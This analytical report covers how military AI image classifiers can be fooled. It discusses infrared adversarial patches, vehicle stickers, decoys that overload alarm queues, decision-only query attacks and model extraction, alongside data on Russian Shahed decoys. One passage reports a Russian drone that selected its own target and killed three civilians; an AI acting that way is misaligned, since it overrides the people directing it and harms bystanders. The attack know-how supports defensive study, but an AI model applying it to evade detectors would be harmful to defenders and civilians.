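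A panel that can change its pattern to suit the background has so far done little better than a single fixed general-purpose patch. With the right pattern for each background, the panel reached 82.4% in open country and 56.3% in the city, compared with 82.4% and 52.8% for the fixed patch. The panel could display only a coarser pattern, which may explain why it did not do better. Switching has helped mainly in comparison with showing the wrong pattern on the same panel. The abstract reports up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the closest figure in the detailed results, 91.2%, is for fixed patches.

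### Unknown detectors and retrained ones

An enemy rarely knows which detector it will face. Of the three groups, only Zhu and colleagues report how well a physical attack designed against one detector works on others. Clothing designed against YOLOv9 alone hid people from YOLOv8 in 50.1% of images and from DINO, which has a quite different design, in 18.6%. Designing the pattern against three detectors at once, none of them YOLOv8 or DINO, raised the rates to 68.3% and 57.3%. Keeping the choice of detector secret thus gives some protection, but less against an enemy who prepares for several.

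The other transfer results come from digital tests and vary widely. Hu and colleagues' pattern for YOLOv3 succeeded 63.3% of the time against one detector and 14.3% against another. Chen and colleagues' pattern for YOLOv5 had success rates from 24.0% to 85.8%. Hu and colleagues call their attack black-box because it needs only confidence scores, but it needs them for a long series of trial patterns. An enemy would be very unlikely to get these scores from a military detector.

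In two digital tests, retraining the detector on attacked images worked much better against one attack than the other. It cut the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack from 86.2% to 28.2%, and redesigning the attack raised that only to 36.9%. Against the clothing, retraining cut the success rate only from 86.4% to 75.1%, though it was the best of the nine defenses tested.

The training data may explain much of this difference. Hu and colleagues used five attacked images for every clean one, while Zhu and colleagues used one for every nine. Zhu and colleagues found that a larger share of attacked images lowered average precision on clean images by more than 10%. Hu and colleagues do not report how their retrained detector performed on clean images, so its better protection may also have come with lower precision on them.

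### Tests on vehicles

The strongest physical evidence for vehicles comes from Zhu and colleagues, who designed metal-film stickers with full knowledge of the Faster R-CNN detector and put them on two real Mercedes cars of the same model. They took 3,688 images from 30 videos recorded in open and underground parking lots.

| Stickers | Car missed, engine running | Car missed, engine off for an hour |
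|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Random shapes | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Optimized shapes | 91.5% | 88.4% |

The small drop after an hour is expected, since the pattern loses contrast as the car cools. The comparison with random shapes is strong evidence that the stickers' design caused the effect.

The test covers fewer views than the paper's claim of success at "various viewing angles" might suggest. The camera stood 1 to 2 meters above the ground, so the real-car results are weak evidence of how well the stickers would work against a drone overhead. The paper tested steeper views only in simulation and on a 1:24 model car. The stickers succeeded 84.9% of the time on the model, but the detector also missed it 19.1% of the time without stickers, so the success rate partly reflects a poor detector.

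The same caution applies to the digital transfer rates of 73 to 96% against six other detectors. YOLOv3, for instance, missed 86.5% of cars with optimized stickers, but also missed 50.0% with random shapes and 25.2% with no stickers.

In the earlier *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), a patch hid a vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%), but according to the car-sticker study, the vehicle was a model. Model cars have no engines, and heat is spread much less evenly across a real car.

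### From pedestrians to missile seekers

None of these physical tests involved a ship, an aircraft, a tank, a missile seeker or a military sight. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret. The closest result comes from TNO's digital overlay, which altered infrared video of military vehicles rather than the vehicles themselves.

The range of 8 meters does not apply directly to a military sensor. Through the same lens, a target at 800 meters appears one-hundredth as tall and wide as it does at 8 meters. Ten times the magnification makes up part of the difference, and more pixels make up more of it. A sharper sensor could help the attacker by preserving the pattern, or help the defender by showing parts of the target that the pattern does not cover.

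An attack designed for one infrared band may not work in another. Chen and colleagues designed their patches for the long-wave band, from 8 to 14 micrometers, and say the patches have no coordinated effect in the mid-wave band, from 3 to 5 micrometers. Many military sensors use mid-wave infrared. A material's emissivity can differ between the two bands, and reflected sunlight is stronger in mid-wave, so a pattern may look different there or disappear.

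Once a missile seeker has found a target, it also predicts where the target will be next and can look for it there. The tests count missed detections and do not measure whether a pattern would break this tracking. Some seekers do not use this kind of detector. Those that Russia apparently hoped to confuse with tires compare the view with stored images, so success against YOLO is weak evidence that an attack would work on them.

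Some of these differences favor the attacker. A vehicle has more room for a pattern than a person does, has no arms that might cover it, and may stay parked in front of one background for days. The pedestrian results show that infrared detectors share the general weakness of image classifiers, but they can't be used to estimate how often a military seeker would fail.

### Hiding in visible light and infrared at once

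A detector that combines visible and infrared images is harder to fool, because the same covering has to work through its color in one and its heat in the other. The insulated clothing, for example, looks ordinary to the eye, which helps the wearer avoid attention, but a detector using an ordinary camera would presumably still recognize a person.

Long and colleagues measured the effect of designing a patch for both visible light and infrared. A patch designed without infrared hid vehicles from a YOLOv5 detector in 41.3% of cases in visible light and 20.7% in infrared. Designing for both raised the rates to 69.2% and 73.8%. These were digital tests, but the researchers also printed the patches, put them on car roofs and filmed them with drones. They report success from about 10 to 100 meters, far beyond the range of the pedestrian tests, but only when the car faced certain directions. They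 do not say how many physical trials they ran. They present one chart as a real-world result, with rates of 71.5% in visible light and 75.6% in infrared, but both numbers also appear among the digital results, so they are poor evidence of a physical success rate.

Huang and colleagues designed patches from materials that differ in both color and emissivity, but tested them only in simulation. The patches hid vehicles from five detectors in 64 to 82% of cases on one collection of drone images, and in 54 to 59% of cases in simulated snow, desert and night scenes. An older attack succeeded in only 15 to 21% of cases in those scenes, so the new design was much less sensitive to the scene. The simulation assumed a warm vehicle, so it did not cover the case in which emissivity patterns fade.

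The most effective attack on combined detectors is also the hardest to carry out. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) shifted the vehicle's infrared image slightly away from its visible one so that the detector could no longer match the two. Against a detector built to combine the images, this shift and a camouflaged patch together hid targets in 57 to 66% of cases across four collections, compared with 24 to 55% for Long and colleagues' patch.

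In the experiment, software erased the target from the infrared image and pasted it back a little to one side. A real vehicle cannot shift its heat this way. The shift represents the mismatch that arises when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different moments, and an enemy on the ground does not control that mismatch. On the one collection where the researchers tested the parts of the attack separately, the camouflaged patch without the shift succeeded 44.2% of the time, also in a digital test.

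## What happens when the enemy controls how many of the objects seen are real targets?

An enemy can defeat a classifier by adding harmless objects around its tanks, without altering the tanks themselves. The classifier still recognizes tanks as well as before, but most of its alarms may be false, and the people who check them run out of time.

### From detection rate to the share of alarms that are real

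Prevalence is the share of real targets among the objects the classifier sees. Write π for the prevalence, d for the detection rate and a for the false-alarm rate. Out of N objects, πN are targets and produce πdN alarms on average. The other (1 − π)N objects produce (1 − π)aN alarms. Therefore

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

The table applies this to a classifier that detects 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 2% of other objects.

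| Prevalence | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 84.1% |
| 1% | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |

A test set in which half the objects are targets gives good estimates of the detection and false-alarm rates from few trials. But although 97.9% of the classifier's alarms are real on such a test, about two in three will be false in a region where one vehicle in a hundred is a target. At that prevalence, finding every target would raise the share of real alarms only from 32.4% to 33.6%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82.8%.

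A change in the mix is fairly easy to handle if the targets and the harmless objects stay the same in kind. The rates d and a then keep their values, and the defender only has to put the new prevalence into the formula. It can even estimate the prevalence from the share r of all objects that trigger an alarm. Since r = πd + (1 − π)a,

π = (r − a) / (d − a).

### Two hundred decoys

A decoy is a new kind of object, built to trigger alarms, so it changes the false-alarm rate as well as the proportion of objects that are real targets. Suppose the same classifier watches 50 targets and 1,000 harmless objects. It raises 67.5 alarms on average, of which 47.5 are for real targets. The enemy now adds 200 objects, and the defender's staff have time to check only 60 alarms, which they pick at random.

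| What the enemy adds | Expected alarms | Share that are real | Real targets found in 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5 | 70.4% | 42 |
| 200 ordinary trucks | 71.5 | 66.4% | 40 |
| 200 decoys that trigger an alarm 60% of the time | 187.5 | 25.3% | 15 |

Each decoy causes as many false alarms as 30 ordinary trucks. Adding the decoys lowers the prevalence of real targets only from 4.8% to 4.0%, but it raises the average false-alarm rate over all harmless objects from 2% to 11.7%.

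A defender who doesn't know about the decoys will still use the old false-alarm rate of 2%. With alarms on 15% of the objects, the formula for π then gives a prevalence of 14%, so the defender concludes that there are about 175 targets and that nearly 90% of the alarms are real. There are actually 50 targets, and three in four alarms are false.

To find 42 targets again, the staff would need time for 167 checks. They could also check the alarms with the highest classifier scores first, instead of picking at random. This recovers most of the loss if decoys tend to score lower than real tanks, but it finds fewer targets than random picking if the enemy has built decoys that score higher, because 120 decoy alarms are enough to fill all 60 checks. The arithmetic is the same if the defender fires a missile at each alarm instead of sending it to an analyst.

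A decoy can do harm even when the defender recognizes it. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that rejecting a decoy still takes up an analyst's attention or a classifier's computing capacity. He calls this a hypothesis, and he founded a company that makes decoys. The claim is surely right when a person has to check each alarm, because the check takes time whatever it reveals. It is less obvious for software, which can usually process another object with little extra computation. Maurin also expects a decoy to work best when it is new, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it.

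### A threshold for the worst prevalence

Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and plotting one against the other gives the detection curve. The defender must choose a point on this curve, and the best choice depends on the prevalence, which the enemy may control.

Let a missed target cost M and a false alarm cost F. The average cost per object is

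πM(1 − d) + (1 − π)Fa.

At a fixed threshold, d and a are fixed too. As the prevalence rises from 0 to 1, the cost therefore moves in a straight line from Fa to M(1 − d), and its highest value is whichever of these is larger. Lowering the threshold raises Fa and reduces M(1 − d). The larger of the two is as small as possible where they are equal:

M(1 − d) = Fa.

This is the same minimax reasoning as in the tank game, except that the enemy chooses the prevalence instead of a disguise. At this threshold the average loss is the same for every prevalence, so the enemy gains nothing by changing it.

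In this example, which uses invented figures, each false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and each missed target a penalty of 10.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost at 1% prevalence | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 99% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loose | 99.8% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

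The middle setting satisfies the condition, since 10 × 1% = 1 × 10%. Its average loss never exceeds 0.10, whereas the strict setting's can reach 0.50 and the loose setting's 0.30.

The middle setting guards against any prevalence, but it can be a worse choice when the defender knows the prevalence. If only 1% of the objects are targets, its loss is four times that of the strict setting. A defender who is sure only that the prevalence is below about 17% should also choose the strict setting, because the strict setting's highest loss over that range is below 0.10. Guarding against every prevalence from 0 to 100% is often too cautious, because few searches take place where most vehicles are missile launchers.

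If no single setting balances the two losses, the defender can switch between two settings at random. With only the strict and loose settings, using the strict one 37% of the time gives an average loss of 0.20, whatever the share of real targets. This is lower than either setting's worst case but higher than a middle setting would give.

The guarantee fails against decoys because it covers only mixes of the targets and harmless objects on which the testers measured d and a. Suppose decoys trigger an alarm 80% of the time at the middle setting. If the enemy sends only decoys, the cost per object is 0.80, eight times the guaranteed maximum. The defender can measure how decoys score and rebalance the costs with decoys in place of ordinary harmless objects, but this helps less the better the decoys are. A perfect decoy triggers alarms as often as a real target, so d equals a at every threshold.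 The costs then balance at a = 10/11, where the cost per object is 0.91. The defender could do equally well by ignoring the sensor and raising an alarm at random for ten objects in eleven.

The calculation also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. That is wrong once the staff are overloaded, because each further false alarm may then take the place of a real target in the queue.

### How the mix has varied in Russian drone attacks

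Russia's long-range drone attacks on Ukraine are the best-documented current case of an enemy controlling the prevalence of real targets. The armed drones are mostly Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran. They fly with decoys, mainly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. According to Maurin, both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar echo until it resembles that of an armed Shahed.

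AP's *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* (November 2024) reported that neither radar nor electronics experts could tell which drones in the air were armed. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (July 2026) described the same difficulty and put the price of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000.

The best figures on the mix of strike drones and decoys come from the Institute for Science and International Security. Its *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066 were decoys. Its *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* gives a similar breakdown for April 2026. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* covers February, and *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in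 Russia*, by the pseudonymous analyst Owl Insight (2026), covers November.

| Period | Drones launched | Share of decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | At least 1,889 in October | More than half | AP |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | Up to about 37% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34% | Institute for Science and International Security |
| Mid-2026, large attacks only | Not given | 35–40% | Frontliner |
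| November 2026 | 6,421 | Unknown, probably low | Owl Insight |

The evidence for the slow decline in the table is weak. AP's figure came from an anonymous person familiar with the factory and from a Ukrainian electronics expert, not from a count. Official counts of strike drones begin only on September 8, 2025. For all of 2025, a paper hosted by NATO put the share of decoys at 35%, while Anokhin's table implies 41%. Anokhin's strike-drone estimates for January to August are each 59% of the month's launches, so they seem to apply the later ratio to earlier months and can't show whether it changed.

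The mix also varies from night to night, and this variation matters more to a defender than the monthly average. On December 5–6, 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, of which about 300 were strike drones and the other 54% were decoys. In small attacks the share of decoys can fall to 20%. Russia evidently adds decoys when it wants to overload the defense. If the defenders that night could have stopped 400 drones but could not tell decoys from strike drones, they would have stopped about 184 of the 300 strike drones, even though they had enough shots for all of them.

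Decoys also distort the defender's success rate. In December 2025 Ukraine stopped 83% of all drones, but if all 886 recorded hits came from strike drones, as Anokhin's calculation assumes, it stopped only 71% of strike drones. The more decoys the enemy sends, the better the overall rate looks, as long as the defenders keep shooting them down.

### Who decides what counts as a decoy?

The Ukrainian military classifies the drones and publishes the counts, so nearly all the data come from the defender. In Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, from October 2025, the Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat gave that ratio but warned that decoys can also carry explosives. AP reported that some decoys carry cameras, which show Russia where the air defenses are. A Gerbera decoy with a small warhead or a camera is partly a real target, so the share of decoys depends on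 how the Air Force counts it. Wreckage can settle individual cases, but the published reports do not explain how the military classifies thousands of drones a month.

Since the summer of 2026, official reports have mostly separated drones by engine type. Jet-powered Shaheds are faster and harder to shoot down, and *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found that their launches rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July. For the week of November 22–28, the Ukrainian General Staff reported shooting down 77% of the jets and 91% of propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys combined, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Because the second figure includes decoys, we can't work out from it how many armed propeller drones got through.

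Owl Insight thinks the number of decoys in November was "highly likely a low number". That doesn't fit well with Frontliner's description of a Russian plan to build about 50,000 decoys and 60,000 attack drones during 2026. Russia may have moved production from decoys to jets, or the plan may have been wrong. The current share of decoys is uncertain because there is no published count.

Even the reported launch totals for October 2026 differ. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives 6,473, while the Air Force's figures in Ukrinform's *У Повітряних силах розповіли, скільки «Бандеролей» і реактивних дронів запустили росіяни* add up to more than 8,700. The lower total covers only Shahed types, so decoys may explain part of the gap, but neither report gives the number of decoys.

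These data show how freely an enemy can change the prevalence, but none of the reports measures how an automated classifier performs. Maurin says that his account of how decoys affect such classifiers is a proposal, not an observed result. People do fall for decoys. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* reported that in January 2026 a Russian drone with a video link flew 200 km to hit a fake F-16 at a Ukrainian air base, even though the fake had drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape.

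### Missile-defense tests with decoys known in advance

The result of testing a system against decoys depends on which decoys the testers choose. That choice has been central to a long dispute over the US defense against long-range missiles, now called Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Its interceptors destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. Because space has no air to slow light objects down, a balloon keeps pace with a heavy warhead, and the interceptor's infrared sensor has to distinguish the warhead from everything flying beside it.

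In a test in June 1997, a sensor flew past a mock warhead and several decoys without trying to hit anything. Software from the contractor, TRW, compared what the sensor saw with signatures that engineers had predicted before the flight. TRW reported that the software had identified the warhead, but Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, disputed this. An outside team of scientists judged the software well designed and expected it to succeed in a later test if the objects looked as predicted. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, noted in a 2002 review that the team had not processed the raw data itself, so it had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

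The condition that the objects look as predicted is crucial. Testers can meet it because they build the decoys and know how they will look, but an enemy has every reason to violate it. The test measured the false-alarm rate on one known kind of decoy, and that rate doesn't apply to other kinds.

In its first attempts to hit a mock warhead, starting in 1999, the program made the task easier by flying only one large balloon beside the warhead. An independent panel had advised this, arguing that hitting a warhead in space was difficult enough without decoys. This was sensible engineering, since choosing the right object is of little use if the interceptor can't hit it. But a hit in such a test is evidence about guidance and steering, and only weak evidence about choosing among objects that an enemy has designed.

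The system was meant to stop missiles from countries that had few of them and little experience. A US National Intelligence Estimate in 1999 judged that even these countries could develop simple countermeasures, including balloon decoys, by the time they flight-tested their missiles. In 2000 a group of scientists convened by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT pointed out that an enemy need not copy a warhead accurately, because it could put the warhead inside a balloon and release many empty balloons with it. If nine empty balloons looked exactly like the one with the warhead, the chance that any of four interceptors was aimed at the right one would be at most 40%, however well they steered.

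Later reviewers did not consider the problem solved. The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that any practical missile defense must distinguish warheads from other objects in space, and that the program had to take this far more seriously. An American Physical Society study group found in 2022 that no system had yet been shown to work against realistic intercontinental missile threats. Details of the decoys in more recent tests are classified, so outsiders can't check how closely they resemble what an enemy would build. The secrecy makes military sense, because an enemy who knew which decoys the interceptor could reject would build different ones.

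## What can an enemy learn about a classifier already in the field?

A classifier is harder to keep secret once it guides weapons, because the enemy can see what those weapons attack, put objects in front of them and search their wreckage. The enemy can also build a similar classifier without any contact with the original.

| Source of knowledge | What the enemy learns | What it costs the enemy |
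|---|---|---|
| Watching engagements | Decisions on objects that happened to be there | Time, and losses it would have suffered anyway |
| Staging trials | Decisions on objects it chose | Whatever it puts at risk, which may be a vehicle |
| Examining captured hardware | Anything from the type of computer to the complete program | A recovery team, a laboratory and some luck, since many weapons explode |
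| Building a stand-in | Everything about a similar classifier, but only a guess about the defender's | Data, engineers and computing |

Watching a classifier in use takes little effort, but the results are hard to interpret. A drone that flies past a tank may have failed to recognize it, or its operator may have wanted a different target. Suppose drones attack 90% of bare tanks and 70% of tanks under nets. The enemy would have to watch about 60 encounters with each kind to establish this difference by the usual statistical standards. Even then, the nets might not be the cause, because crews may use them mostly where drones have a poor view. Lowd and Meek, who studied attackers that learn by experiment, left open how much an attacker can learn from observation alone.

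### Trials that reveal only a decision

An enemy can query a fielded classifier by staging a trial, in which it presents an input and sees how the classifier responds. If the classifier is on a weapon in flight, the enemy usually learns only whether the weapon attacks, and never the confidence score behind that decision.

An enemy who varies only one thing can find the point where a classifier fails by observing a few of its decisions. Suppose the classifier recognizes a vehicle until a certain share of it is covered. If the enemy tests the middle of the remaining range each time, each trial halves that range. Three trials narrow it to an eighth, which is probably as precisely as a crew can arrange a net, and ten narrow it to 1 part in 1,024.

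This assumes that the answers contain no noise and that the decision switches only once along the scale. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, it carries only about 0.28 bits instead of 1, and reaching the precision of ten halvings takes at least 36 trials on average.

Real disguises have many features. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find the smallest change that gets an input past a classifier, if the attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, because the attacker can measure each feature separately. Measuring twenty features to one part in a thousand would take a few hundred queries.

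The number of queries an attacker needs grows much faster when features matter only in combination. In one of Lowd and Meek's examples, a classifier passes just two combinations of yes/no features. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by guessing. With twenty features, there are more than a million combinations.

Even a linear classifier is hard to learn completely when its features are yes/no, because working out whether a particular feature ever affects the answer is NP-hard. But an attacker can evade the classifier without learning all of it. If all changes are equally hard to make, Lowd and Meek's algorithm uses a polynomial number of queries to find a disguise with at most twice as many changes as necessary.

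In tests of the algorithm on two spam filters, an attacker who could change any of 23,000 English words needed a median of 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against the other. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words reduced the medians to 10,000 and 25,000. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search failed at the start because no change it tried switched the filter's answer.

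Attacks on deep networks have become more efficient since then. The first decision-only attack on photograph classifiers, in 2017, needed over 100,000 queries to find a small change reliably. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compares it with its successors on a standard network. The table gives the median number of queries per photograph. A query counts as flagged if the classifier still gives the class the attacker wants to avoid.

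| Attack | Limit on the change | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Sum-of-squares norm of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack (the first) | Sum-of-squares norm of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | Sum-of-squares norm of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | Sum-of-squares norm of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| RayS | Maximum norm of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

### When a failed attempt costs a vehicle

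Researchers had mostly tried to reduce the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure when a flagged query has consequences, such as a social network suspending the account that uploaded a forbidden image. They propose

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged.

For a tank crew, a flagged query is a trial in which the weapon recognizes the tank and attacks it. At least half of the queries in the table were flagged. Most of the query attacks listed there test random changes close to the classifier's boundary, halve the range in which the boundary lies, or do both. Either method puts about half of the queries or more on the flagged side.

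An enemy can make the search along a range safer, but can't easily do the same for the random checks. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the search to finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Someone with two can drop the first from widely spaced floors until it breaks, then use the second to test the floors in between. For a single scale with 1,000 steps, this approach gives the following numbers.

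| Search | Trials | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 on average |
| Coarse steps, then fine ones | Up to about 63 | At most 2 |
| Fine steps from the safe side | Up to 1,000 | At most 1 |

The enemy can therefore save vehicles by making more harmless trials, but those also use up resources. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that one of the stealthy attacks makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. They estimate that on a social network with a daily posting limit, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. Their own search method chooses its steps according to how much a flagged query counts relative to an unflagged one. If a flagged query counts 1,000 times as much, the weighted total of queries is about 2.5 times as high with halving as with their method.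 In war, the number of harmless trials depends on how often the defender's weapons come past, which the enemy does not control.

A search through many features still produces many flagged queries. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, the stealthy version of RayS needed a median of 79 flagged queries per image, compared with 172 for the original. If each flagged query meant a lost tank, the enemy would lose more tanks than a typical tank battalion has, and would get a disguise for only a single image. An enemy could learn one or two simple facts from live engagements, such as how much netting is enough, but it could not run a full optimization.

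Decoys reverse which side loses more when the weapon attacks. A decoy's builder wants the weapon to attack it. If the weapon ignores the decoy, the enemy can use it again, and if the weapon attacks, the enemy loses some foam or plywood while the weapon's owner loses a munition. An enemy can therefore learn what causes false alarms much sooner than what causes misses.

### Can decisions reveal the whole network?

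An attacker who recovered a network's parameters could design white-box attacks without further trials. Cryptographers have studied how to recover the parameters from the network's decisions alone. Their method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The boundary between two classes then consists of flat pieces and bends only where a unit switches on or off. An attacker who locates enough of these bends can work out the units' weights, one layer at a time.

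In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) gave the first method of this kind whose queries and computing time both grow polynomially. They demonstrated it on a network with 935,370 parameters, but only as a proof of concept. To save time, their program read some quantities directly from inside the network, and they assumed that the earlier layers had already been recovered perfectly.

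The growth is not always polynomial. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack. Finding inputs at which such a unit switches off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to carry out the whole attack on trained deep networks using only the networks' decisions. Their networks had about 14,000 parameters and classified small pictures of digits or clothing. The attack took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. The copies gave the same answer as the originals on 98.5 to 100% of test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures.

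Nearly all the queries went into finding the bends. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes a later step, which sorts the bends by unit, several orders of magnitude faster. This saves computing time, but the attack still needs billions of queries. The paper also covers a small convolutional network, a type more common in image recognition.

Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any list of high-precision numbers as an input. An enemy who parks vehicles in a field has neither that knowledge nor that control. At one trial a second, 5 billion trials would take about 160 years.

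An enemy that captures a working weapon may be able to feed it images and read its answers, even if the chip protects its program. Debenedetti and colleagues mention devices protected this way as targets for decision-only attacks. At 30 images a second, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries would take about a minute, and the enemy would lose no vehicles. Copying even one of Ito and colleagues' small networks would take more than five years at that speed, and practical detectors have millions of parameters. Encryption can therefore stop an enemy from copying the network, but the enemy may still be able to test disguises unless the device also erases itself or refuses to run.

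### Recovered hardware in Ukraine

Ukraine has recovered computers suited to image recognition from several Russian weapons. Russia is the defender here because it fields the classifier. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes a drone that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, and killed three people. According to Ukrainian officials and experts, operators sent it toward the station, but it selected its own target on the final approach. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks.

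Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, commercial computers that cost several hundred dollars, in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Researchers examined a module and found unencrypted data, including images of terrain and code that listed the categories of objects to recognize and attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition code was readable, but it covers the same investigation.

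Ukraine can use a list of categories to decide which objects to hide or imitate. But to learn which views of a propane tank the program misses, investigators would need the trained network in working order, or at least a device that still responds to queries.

There is less evidence about other weapons. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. In a lawyer's newsletter, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) counted nine Nvidia entries for seven types of weapon in the agency's public database. Wreckage may also be too damaged to read. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) describes two guidance units whose Jetson parts were damaged but recognizable.

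| What Ukraine may have obtained | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| A computer that could run a classifier | Several types of drone and one missile |
| Readable data and code | One investigation, published in August 2026 |
| The trained network in working order | None in these accounts |
| A disguise or decoy designed with that network | None in these accounts |

These accounts also do not describe anyone running tests to find out what a Russian drone recognizes. This is only weak evidence that no such tests happened, because an army that had learned to fool an enemy's drones would have good reason to keep it secret.

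### Stand-in models and RAND's knowledge experiment

An enemy that captures nothing can train its own classifier on public images, starting from a common open-source model, and hope that attacks that fool this stand-in also fool the fielded one. Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters by training a classifier that was right 73% of the time and attacking it at five levels of attacker knowledge.

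| What the attacker knows | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the network's design | 18% |
| The training data | 16% |
| The design | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images of everyday things in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The attack was one of the simplest, a single step that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more likely to err. The order of the rows therefore matters more than the figures, though the order of the second and third rows depends on a difference of only one percentage point.

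Keeping the classifier secret helped, but the attacker who knew nothing about it still lowered its accuracy by 55 points, compared with 65 for an attacker with full knowledge. Blurring the first attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor raised the defender's accuracy from 18% to 20%. In war, the enemy's data would probably differ from the defender's much more than these blurred images did.

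Some attacks on detectors have transferred less well. The insulated clothing lost most of its effect against an infrared detector of a very different design. It lost much less when its makers designed it against several detectors at once, so an enemy gains by building more than one stand-in. Designing an attack for the wrong type of sensor can be a greater obstacle, since TNO's digital overlay for visible light did little against infrared detectors.

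Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to recover from the theft of a classifier. The defender splits its training data, trains a separate classifier on each part, and switches to a spare if the enemy steals the one in use. But the attack that reduced a classifier trained on all the data to 18% accuracy reduced classifiers trained on a third of it to 10 to 12%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such spares usually do more harm than good unless a white-box attack is very likely.

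They recommended that the Department of Defense repeat the experiment on its own models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since planned field exercises that could supply more realistic figures. According to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones in events of at least seven days each. The team's access will range from white-box to black-box, with a further level called hidden-box. The work is classified and DARPA must approve any publication, so the public may never see the results.

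### Reliability that depends on exposure

Because the enemy learns from use, a fielded classifier does not have a single success rate. Let s₀ be its success rate against an enemy that has not yet found a weakness, and s₁ its rate afterwards. Suppose each engagement gives the enemy a chance h of learning enough to find one. After n engagements,

expected success rate = s₁ + (s₀ − s₁)(1 − h)ⁿ.

The table uses invented values of 95% for s₀, 30% for s₁ and 1% for h.

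| Engagements so far | Expected success rate in the next one | Average success rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | – |
| 20 | 83% | 89% |
| 100 | 54% | 71% |
| 500 | 30% | 43% |

A test before fielding can measure s₀ but gives no information about h. In practice the enemy learns gradually and needs time to analyze its findings and equip its units, so the real decline would start later and be less smooth.

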